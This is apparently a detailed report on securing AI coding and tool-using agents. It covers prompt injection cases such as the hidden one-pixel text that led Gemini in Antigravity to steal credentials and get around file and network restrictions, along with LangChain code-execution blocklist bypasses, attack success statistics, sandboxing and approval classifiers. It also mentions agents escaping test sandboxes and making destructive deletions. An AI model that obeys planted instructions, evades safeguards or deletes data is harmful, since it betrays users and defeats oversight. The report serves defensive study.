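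*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang et al., 2024) attributes the problem to language models working directly on text, with no formal way to tell instructions from data. A program can send a customer's name to a database separately from the command, but a prompt has no equivalent. Developers label tool results and train models to give them less authority than the user's request, but nothing forces a model to respect the labels.

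Security researchers use software to trace untrusted data through a program to a "sink", a function that an attacker could misuse, such as one that runs shell commands. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) summarises earlier research in which text from a model triggered such dangerous operations in agent software. Data is hard to trace when it passes through a model, because the model may copy, rephrase or ignore an attacker's words. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) tested whether models could predict, from an application's code, prompt and output, if a given piece of the prompt would reach a sink. GPT-5.5 scored only 50.0% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

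### From a web page to stolen credentials

Willison has collected many attacks on agents in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. The security company PromptArmor demonstrated one of them in 2025 against Antigravity, Google's code editor with a built-in agent. In the demonstration, a developer wants to connect a program to an outside service and has the agent read a web page presented as a guide.

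The page contains instructions in type one pixel high. A person sees an ordinary guide, but the agent receives the page as text, in which the hidden instructions look like any other sentences. The harness adds this observation to the conversation, and the model, Google's Gemini, treats the instructions as part of its task. It collects passwords and code from the developer's files through the harness, which runs each action with the developer's permissions and adds the results to the context as new observations. Gemini then has a second agent, which operates a web browser, send the stolen data in a request to a site that the attacker can monitor.

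PromptArmor reported that two default settings should have prevented the attack. One stopped the agent's file-reading tool from opening the file of passwords, so Gemini printed the file with a shell command instead. The other limited the browser to approved sites, but the list included a public service that lets anyone create a web address and inspect the requests it receives. Google could block this version of the attack by removing that service from the list and applying the file restriction to shell commands, but the model could still follow hidden instructions on other web pages.

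A file in a code repository can carry an attack just as the web page can. An agent asked to fix a bug will usually read the project's documentation and the comments in its code, and in an open project a stranger may have written those comments.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker can use the untrusted content to make the agent send out the private data. Removing any one of the three prevents this theft, but doing so is difficult because an email assistant needs all three, and even opening a link can send data out. An agent without an outgoing channel can still do other damage, such as deleting files.

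Attackers have started to plant such instructions on the open web. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) describes scans by Google and the security company Forcepoint. Many of the instructions Google found were pranks, such as telling an agent to "tweet like a bird", but malicious ones increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Forcepoint found a page with complete instructions for making a PayPal payment, aimed at agents that can spend money. Neither company saw evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. A count of planted instructions also does not measure how many agents obeyed them.

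### Frameworks that ran whatever the model wrote

In the Antigravity attack, the model misused tools that its developers had given it deliberately. Some early agent software had a simpler fault, which was to pass the model's text straight to an interpreter. LangChain, the library for building agents, had a component called LLMMathChain that answered mathematical questions. It worked roughly like this:

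```python
code = model("Write Python code to answer: " + question)
exec(code)
```

Python's `exec` runs any program, not just arithmetic, so someone who could influence the question could try to get the model to write a program that read files or contacted another machine. MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), the public record of the flaw, lists LangChain up to version 0.0.131 as affected. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity.

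LangChain's developers replaced `exec` in this component with numexpr, a library for evaluating numerical expressions, intending to limit the model to calculations. However, numexpr itself used Python's `eval` function, and an attacker could still run arbitrary code through it, according to a second record, CVE-2023-39631. A later version of numexpr checked each expression before evaluating it and rejected suspicious ones, and LangChain then required that version.

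The library's program-aided chain, based on the PAL method of 2022, was harder to repair because its purpose was to run Python. After a 2023 report (CVE-2023-36258), the developers added a check that rejected programs with imports or certain function names, including `exec` and `eval`. Another report that year (CVE-2023-44467) showed that a program could import code through a function missing from the list, so they added its name. A third report, in 2024 (CVE-2024-27444), showed that a program could get around the longer list by using Python's internal attributes, and the developers banned those too.

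The lists kept failing because Python offers many ways to express the same operation. A sandbox can block the operation no matter how the program expresses it.

*Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025) examined 529 reported vulnerabilities in 77 projects related to language models and found 50.3% of them in the application layer, which includes frameworks such as LangChain. It also analysed 63,243 publicly deployed applications affected by remotely exploitable flaws. These totals cover many kinds of flaw, so they do not show how many came from executing a model's output.

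### How often attacks succeed

AgentDojo, published in 2024, was an early benchmark of prompt injection against agents that make several tool calls. It has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: office work, the messaging service Slack, travel booking and banking. Debenedetti and colleagues combined these with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. In one, the user wants to pay a bill and the attacker wants the agent to transfer as much money as possible to another account. A program checks the final state of the accounts or files, because the injection might also work on a language model used as a judge.

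The main attack was a message telling the agent to complete the attacker's task before the user's. It succeeded in less than 25% of cases against the best agents of the time, and in 8% when a separate detector screened the tool results. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, possibly because weak models often failed at the attacker's task even when they tried it. Developers have since replaced all of these models, and the attack did not adapt to the agent it targeted.

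Later tests used stronger attacks. In a public competition, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models without the user noticing, and they succeeded at least once against every model (Dziemian, 2026). Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition, also produces a benchmark. Developers report results on it in their system cards, which describe how they tested a model.

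According to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 gives an attack success rate on this benchmark of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates were 3.1% and 20.0%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a rate of 5.5% within 15 attempts for Opus 5's predecessor, Opus 4.8.

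Gray Swan has since published its own results. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open model from Nvidia. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. A company's choice of model can therefore matter a great deal. Gray Swan has issued a second version of its benchmark, so the 2.3% for Argon may not be comparable with the 2.0% for Opus 5.

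The ranking of models can depend on the test. In OpenAI's own tests of hidden instructions, reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. The order was reversed on Gray Swan's benchmark, where the attack success rates within 15 attempts were 20.0% against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna.

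### Why a rate per attempt understates the risk

An attacker can try repeatedly and only has to succeed once. The next table compares the success rate on one attempt with the rate after several. The last column shows what the later rate would be if attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat.

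| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | nearly 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

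The measured rates are lower than predicted, probably because successful attacks cluster around particular weaknesses, much as agents' errors cluster in particular tasks. They are still several times the rate for a single attempt. A determined attacker can also look for these weaknesses and learn from each failure, which a test with a fixed number of attempts may not capture.

An attacker only has to hide instructions in a web page once, because every agent that reads the page is a new attempt. If the instructions work 0.2% of the time and 10,000 agents read the page, about 20 will follow them.

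A test in which every attack fails also needs careful interpretation. Attacks on Opus 5 in a web browser failed in all 129 scenarios that Anthropic tested, but this result is compatible with attacks succeeding in about 2% of similar scenarios. All 200 attacks on Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment also failed. VentureBeat reports that 7.03% of attacks on a later model, Opus 4.8, succeeded in coding tests without safeguards, and 2.09% succeeded with them. The newer model is unlikely to be so much worse, so the attacks had probably become stronger or the tests had changed.

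### Training and filters

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in tool results. The progress from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5 suggests that this helps, though system cards don't isolate the effect of training. Commenting on a case in which 6,000 attempts had failed, Willison (2026) agrees that training appears to make attacks much harder, but he still advises against using an agent where an injection could cause irreversible damage. If future attempts resembled those 6,000, the true success rate would probably be below 0.05%, but attackers can use different methods.

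Training on more attacks does not always make a model safer. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. They attacked a small model, Qwen3-4B, with two automated tools and retrained separate copies of it on each tool's successful attacks. One tool found 7,132 attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers then tried three new attacks on 40 cases that had already proved vulnerable. The most effective of these hijacked the model trained on the larger collection in 19 cases and the other model in 11.

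The difference of eight cases is small, but the larger collection also produced the weaker defence in three of four experiments. The researchers think this happens because an automated tool keeps rewording a trick that works, so a model may see thousands of versions of a few attacks. Their method, PIPETTE, rewards the tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who rewrote their instructions over about 250 tries still succeeded in up to 10% of the 40 difficult cases.

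A filter, by contrast, leaves the model unchanged and screens the model's input. A filter is easy to add to an existing agent, but one that discards a suspicious email also discards the information the user needed from it. An attacker who cannot take control of such an agent can therefore still stop it from working. In the same research, a filter called PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than PIPETTE under one type of attack, but the agent completed only 16.19% of its users' tasks.

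Filters also miss attacks. When Opus 4.6 operated a computer with Anthropic's safeguards on, attackers succeeded in 57.1% of cases within 200 attempts. Microsoft combines filters with "spotlighting", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, but the response to that text still depends on the model.

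### Writing the program before reading the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and other researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, assumes that a model will sometimes fall for an injection and limits what happens next. Suppose a shop manager asks an agent to find the delivery date on a supplier's web page and email it to her colleague Priya. CaMeL first has a model write a program from her request alone, before anything fetches the page:

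```python
notice = read_page("supplier.example/deliveries")
date = extract("the delivery date", notice)
priya = find_contact("Priya")
send_email(to=priya, body=date)
```

A second model, which cannot call tools, carries out the `extract` step. If the page contains instructions to email the customer list to a stranger, only this second model reads them. Its output goes into `date` and cannot add a line to the program.

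Even when the program is fixed, an attacker might control a value that it uses. For example, if the manager had asked the agent to send an order to the address given on the page, an attacker could have changed that address. CaMeL therefore runs the program in its own interpreter, which labels every value with its source and who may read it. A value calculated from other values inherits their labels. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. The policy might allow an email to an address from the manager's contacts, but require her approval if the address came from a web page and the message contains private data.

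If the interpreter, labels and policies are correct, untrusted text cannot change which operations the program contains or send data anywhere the policy forbids. Unlike a success rate, this guarantee holds however persuasive the text is and however often the attacker tries.

CaMeL does not guarantee that the data is true. The supplier's page could still trick the second model into returning the wrong date, and Priya would receive it. Someone also has to write the policies. A loose policy may let private data out, while a strict one may require approval so often that people stop reading the requests. Information can also leak indirectly. If a program visits an outside page only when a customer's balance is negative, the page's owner can infer from a visit that the balance is negative.

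*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises CaMeL's use of a restricted form of Python, because features such as error handling make it difficult to prove how information flows. It recommends a smaller language with bounded loops and simple conditions. It also points out that an ordinary sandbox that permits email cannot distinguish a normal message from one that contains stolen data, whereas CaMeL can check where the contents came from. Microsoft's FIDES also tracks the flow of information to block injections.

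*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was much more secure on AgentDojo than several simpler defences, at a "comparatively modest utility cost". In the CaMeL developers' own evaluation, the agent completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with CaMeL and 84% without any defence.

The drawback could be greater when the next step depends on what the agent finds. A coding agent has to read a failing test before it can decide what to change, and an assistant asked to "do what Priya's email says" must take instructions from the email. The earlier invoice program had the same limitation. Text in an invoice could not have changed its steps, but the program also missed the overdue invoice.

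## Who runs the code and how it is isolated

CaMeL limits what a program may do with data, but the damage a bad program can do also depends on what the computer running it can reach, whether the harm comes from an attacker or a mistake by the model.

### Four places to run a program

The model provider can run the code on its own servers, as Anthropic does with its hosted Python and OpenAI does with the cloud version of its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two phases in a Codex cloud run. During setup, the container can use the network to install packages and has access to any passwords or keys the customer has configured. OpenAI removes these secrets before the agent starts work, and the agent works offline unless the customer allows internet access. A faulty program can damage the copy of the project in the container but cannot reach the customer's machine.

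Claude Code, Cursor and the local version of Codex run code on the user's machine, where a command normally has all the user's permissions. The model usually runs elsewhere, so when the agent reads a file, the harness sends the contents to the model provider. Running the code locally therefore does not keep the data private.

A company can also run the agent in its own cloud account and call a model hosted elsewhere. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes such a design for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines. The agent sends each request to a gateway, which checks the tool and its arguments. Separate tool servers hold the credentials, and model-written programs run in sandboxes that have none.

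The fourth option is a specialised sandbox service. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) reports that E2B and Vercel Sandbox run customers' code in microVMs. The harness can stay on the customer's servers and send only the programs to the service.

| Where the code runs | Who can see the data | Who holds the credentials | Who can stop a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider's servers | The provider | The provider, if the customer supplies them | The customer or the provider |
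| User's machine | The user, and the provider for anything in the context | The user, and often any program the user runs | The user |
| Customer's cloud | The customer and its cloud company, and the model provider for anything in the context | The customer's tool servers | The customer's administrators |
| Sandbox service | The service, and the model provider for anything in the context | The customer's harness, unless the customer copies them into the sandbox | The customer or the service |

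Stopping a run ends the program but does not recall requests it has already sent, such as the deletion request at PocketOS.

In all four arrangements, data loss first harms the people who needed the data, as it did at PocketOS. The contract determines whether a supplier must compensate them, and standard cloud software contracts commonly cap what the supplier owes. Using several suppliers can also make it harder to establish who was at fault.

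### What separates a program from the machine

The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls files, memory and network connections. To open a file, for example, a program makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel. Most of the boundaries developers put around model-written code differ in which kernel handles these calls.

The simplest boundary restricts an ordinary process, meaning a running program. On a Mac, Codex uses Seatbelt, which is part of the operating system. On Linux, it combines bubblewrap, which gives a process a limited view of the files, with seccomp, which blocks chosen system calls. The restrictions also cover any program the process starts. A restricted process still uses the machine's own kernel and any files the rules allow, and it starts almost as quickly as an unrestricted one.

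A container gives a group of processes its own file system and network settings, so a program inside cannot access the host's files unless someone shares a folder with it. Containers usually start in under a second, and calculations inside them run at close to normal speed. But all containers on a machine share its kernel, so a single kernel flaw may let a program escape the container.

gVisor, developed by Google, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel runs as an ordinary program, in what engineers call user space, and handles the container's system calls. An attacker therefore has fewer ways to reach the host's kernel. The extra layer takes time, though. In 2019 Young and colleagues found that system calls were 2.2 times slower under gVisor and that opening a file was 216 times slower. Google has since redesigned how gVisor handles both, so the penalty is probably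 smaller now. It matters most for programs that open many files and least for those that mainly calculate.

A microVM has its own kernel, and features built into the processor keep it apart from the host. To escape, a program would have to break through the virtual machine monitor, the software that runs the microVM. In 2020 Agache and colleagues at Amazon reported that Firecracker, the company's microVM, could start running a program in as little as 125 milliseconds and added less than 5 megabytes of memory use. Loading Python, its packages and the project takes longer, so the Agent Sandbox project for Kubernetes can keep a pool of sandboxes already running.

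WebAssembly is a format for compiled programs, which software called a runtime executes inside its own process. A program can use only its own block of memory and the functions that the runtime gives it, so it cannot open a file unless the runtime provides a function for doing so. In 2019 the internet company Fastly reported that its runtime could start a program in under 50 microseconds. In browser tests that year, Jangda and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 45% in Firefox and 55% in Chrome compared with ordinary compiled programs. A larger drawback for agents is that many Python packages contain parts compiled for an ordinary operating system, which someone has to rebuild for WebAssembly.

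Agents have broken out of isolated environments in tests, so it is worth having further limits outside the sandbox.

### One mistaken deletion in three environments

Suppose an agent has to clear out old files from a folder before it rebuilds a shop's website. It writes this shell command:

```bash
rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*
```

`rm -rf` deletes folders and everything in them without a confirmation prompt. The agent's command used the variable `BUILD_DIR` for the folder's name, but nobody had set it, so the command became `rm -rf /*`, which targets everything on the machine.

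With no isolation, the command deletes every file the user has permission to delete, including the project and the rest of the home directory. In a container, the damage depends on what the developer has shared with it. Developers often mount the project folder, so programs in the container work on the real folder. The command then deletes the project along with the container's own files, but the rest of the home directory is safe. In a microVM that holds a copy of the project, the command destroys only the copy and any work the agent has not yet sent back.

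The original project survives in the last case because the agent worked on a copy. If the agent had worked on the mounted project, a microVM would not have protected it any more than the container did. SideKernel, the microVM sandbox that Prasakis built for Macs, mounts the current folder automatically, and he acknowledges that an agent can destroy anything in it. Codex limits this kind of damage by making the `.git` folder read-only. This folder holds the project's version history, so a developer can still recover any work saved there.

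Public reports suggest that damage inside the project is common. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 reports of agents misusing files, of which 207 described actual harm or a demonstrated attack. In 58% of those 207, the harm stayed inside the project. Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% involved data that nobody could fully recover. People are more likely to report serious losses than minor ones, so these shares may not hold for all mistakes.

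Now suppose the agent also has a valid token for the shop's cloud storage, because it has to upload the finished site. It decides to remove an old test folder but gets the name wrong:

```http
DELETE /folders/product-photos HTTP/1.1
Host: storage.example
Authorization: Bearer [the shop's token]
```

The storage service checks the token, finds that it is valid and deletes the product photos.

| | No isolation | Container with the project mounted | MicroVM with a copy |
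|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of the home directory | Deleted | Safe | Safe |
| Original project | Deleted | Deleted | Safe |
| Photos in cloud storage | Deleted | Deleted | Deleted |

The request looks the same to the storage service in all three cases. The photos are on the service's machines, so isolating the agent's kernel and files does not protect them.

### Limits on networks, credentials and deletions

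A network allowlist blocks connections to every site not on the list. Anthropic explains that when Claude Code's sandbox is on, shell commands can reach the internet only through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks each destination. Leaving the storage service off the allowlist would have saved the photos, but it would also have prevented the agent from uploading the website. An allowlist cannot permit uploads to a site while blocking deletions there.

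If the storage company offers a narrower token that permits uploads but not deletions, using it would prevent the mistake. Podala Narasimha recommends limiting an agent that works for an employee to actions that both the agent and the employee have permission to take. He also recommends credentials that expire quickly. This limits how long a thief can use a stolen token, but it does not prevent the agent from making a mistake while it is still working.

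A harness can also keep a credential out of the sandbox. In SideKernel, a proxy on the host adds Claude Code's credentials to each request after it leaves the microVM, so the agent cannot leak them. If a developer used the same method for the storage token, the agent could not copy the token, but the proxy would add it to deletion requests as well as uploads.

Time and memory limits stop a faulty program from running forever or slowing down other programs. Podala Narasimha's design gives each sandbox one processor core, one gigabyte of memory and half a gigabyte of temporary storage. These limits would not have saved the photos, because a single deletion request uses almost no resources.

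A snapshot, a saved copy of files at one moment, can be used to undo changes. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the original files until the user accepts them. It also saves intermediate states, so the agent can see what each command changed and return to an earlier state. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, and the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked like part of the task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time with or without YoloFS, but they interrupted the user less often with it.

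Snapshots protect only the files they cover, and they must be stored where the agent cannot delete them. PocketOS's ordinary backups were stored where the agent could. Restoring a snapshot also cannot recall a sent email or make a leaked password secret again.

The service that carries out a deletion can refuse it even if the agent has a valid token. In Podala Narasimha's design, Kubernetes applies this rule to every request from an agent's account to change a running application:

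```text
request.operation != 'DELETE'
```

Kubernetes rejects the agent's deletion requests and returns a message telling the agent to propose the change for review. Because Kubernetes itself enforces this rule, it applies even if someone steals the agent's token and bypasses the gateway. A second rule prevents the agent from reducing an application to zero running copies, which would also shut the application down. This design is a proposal, presented without measurements of how well it works.

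A service can also delay a deletion, as Railway now does, or ask a person to confirm it. The confirmation has to depend on something the agent does not have, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. If the service only requires an extra field such as `"confirm": true`, the agent can fill it in.

### What happens when people approve each action

A harness can ask the user before it runs a risky command. But Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these permission prompts. Most of these commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, which suggests that they review plans more critically.

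Anthropic tested this more directly with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The company's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing at risk, so they may have been less careful than people protecting their own data. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. Still, the gap is large. The automatic reviewer blocked 800 commands that people approved, while people blocked only six that it missed. Using both would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%.

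The decline during a session matches earlier research on browser warnings, summarised in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which found that people pay less attention to a warning after they have seen it many times. Prompts also often contain too little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most show only the raw command on a single line. In the earlier example, a user would have seen `rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*` and could not have told from the prompt that the variable was empty.

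A similar change occurs when people review finished code. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote fewer comments on individual lines. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same period. Some reviewers may have learned when to trust an agent, so inattention may not explain the whole rise.

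Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. At OpenAI, some employees had set Codex to allow every command beginning with `python` without a prompt. This permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files and use the network.

### How automatic approval works and errs

Both companies now offer a second model that reviews actions in place of the user. In Codex, it reviews only requests to act outside the sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user under manual approval. The reviewing model approved 713 of these and rejected seven. After four of the rejections, the agent found a safer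 way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

Claude Code's automatic reviewer, which Anthropic calls a classifier, covers more actions because the sandbox is usually off. The harness first applies any rules the user has set, then allows most read-only actions and edits in the project folder. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier. According to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier by default blocks mass deletion in cloud storage and the permanent destruction of files that existed before the session. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

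When Claude Code sends a request to the classifier, it leaves out the results of earlier tool calls, so hidden instructions in a web page cannot manipulate the classifier directly. But this removes information that the classifier may need to judge a command. For example, the text of `git reset --hard` does not show whether the command would discard unsaved work. Claude Code therefore checks the state of the project and sends the result to the classifier.

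Code actions are harder to review than single tool calls. When a user turns on Claude Code's Code Mode, the classifier reviews each program once before it runs, but does not review each tool call as the program makes it. If a program looks up each customer's refund and then pays it, the classifier approves the program before anyone knows the amounts. A user can still set a rule that blocks a particular tool or requires a prompt for each call to it.

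These reviewers miss some dangerous actions. OpenAI's reviewer rejected 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent went too far, for example by deleting data or weakening security. It caught 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data. That fell to 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say many of the missed cases were not serious. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, attacked Anthropic's classifier with artificial cases, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved the classifier.

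Approval rates in real use do not measure how often a reviewer is wrong. OpenAI's reviewer approved 99% of the requests it received, but some of those approvals may have been mistakes that nobody noticed.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic approval. These figures fit the experiment with paid testers, but they are weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and may have used the modes for different work. Two other limitations are that a model graded the harm and that Anthropic does not report what share of all sessions its systems flagged in each mode.

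Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, tested prompt injections against both products. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with automatic approval. This is weak evidence that the classifier works, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Claude models without it. For GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the success rate was 5.83% with automatic review and 19.03% with full access. Full access also turns off the sandbox, so the reviewer may not account for the whole difference. OpenAI has since released a new version of the reviewer.

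### What three coding agents do by default

Codex and Claude Code now have different default protections. According to OpenAI's June 2026 documentation, Codex relies mainly on the sandbox and asks the user about exceptions. Claude Code has started interactive sessions with the classifier on since version 2.1.283, but its sandbox is off by default. The entries for Cursor come from Zhong and colleagues' comparison of six coding agents.

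| | Codex | Claude Code | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for shell commands | On | Off | On |
| Editing files in the project | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Who decides on riskier actions | The user | The classifier | The user, if a command fails in the sandbox |

Product defaults change quickly. The same comparison lists Claude Code as asking before it edits project files, which was true before automatic approval became the default. Its entries for Cursor may also be out of date. Defaults can also depend on the situation. Codex recommends read-only access for folders without version control, where mistakes are harder to undo. When a developer runs Claude Code from a script without choosing a mode, it returns to manual approval and denies any action that would need an answer from the user.

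When Claude Code's sandbox is turned on, it covers shell commands, but the built-in file tools and any local MCP servers still run outside it. If a command fails in the sandbox, the agent can ask to run it again outside it. If the sandbox cannot start, for example because a required program is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user has changed a setting. A developer can put everything behind one boundary by running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine, as Anthropic recommends.

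Users also write their own rules in an instruction file that the model reads, but the harness cannot enforce most of them. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared security rules from such files with Claude Code's built-in controls. An automated classifier estimated that the controls could enforce 16.6% of the rules, but people who checked a sample of the rules it had marked as enforceable confirmed only about a third, so the estimate was much too high. The controls can block a named command or folder, but they cannot enforce a rule such as "never commit secrets", which depends on what a file contains.

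### How strict the limits should be

Strict isolation has the advantage that a boundary in the operating system does not depend on a model's judgement or a user's attention. Podala Narasimha argues that developers should assume an attacker fully controls the agent and limit what the agent can reach. These limits also contain ordinary mistakes. Filters that look for dangerous commands are a poor substitute. In 52 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, a filter failed because it checked the text of a command and not its effect, the same weakness as LangChain's lists of banned functions.

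But strict limits also block useful work. In 41 of the reports, the sandbox did not fit the task, and in some of these it blocked tests, builds or access to a graphics processor. Cheng and colleagues' chemistry task is another example, because the agent needed the internet to install software. Trębacz and colleagues warn that frustrated users switch to full access or write overly broad exceptions. A strict default can therefore leave users less protected than a looser one they would have kept.

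People may go without a sandbox more often because they haven't considered one than because sandboxes are inconvenient. In an informal survey by Prasakis, only 26 of 68 people who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox, and 60% of those who had never used one said they had never considered it. People who had used sandboxes complained most often about network connections and having to set up their tools again. Most respondents were engineers from his own networks, so the survey is a poor guide to users in general.

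A company can keep the boundary and make it easier to work within. In its internal setup, OpenAI requires Codex to stay in the sandbox but adds employees' usual development folders to it and sends requests for exceptions to the automatic reviewer. For most coding, a copy of the project gives the agent similar freedom, because a developer can discard the copy if something goes wrong. An agent that issues refunds has no such copy, so the shop needs a payment service that caps the amount the agent can refund and holds larger refunds until a person approves them.
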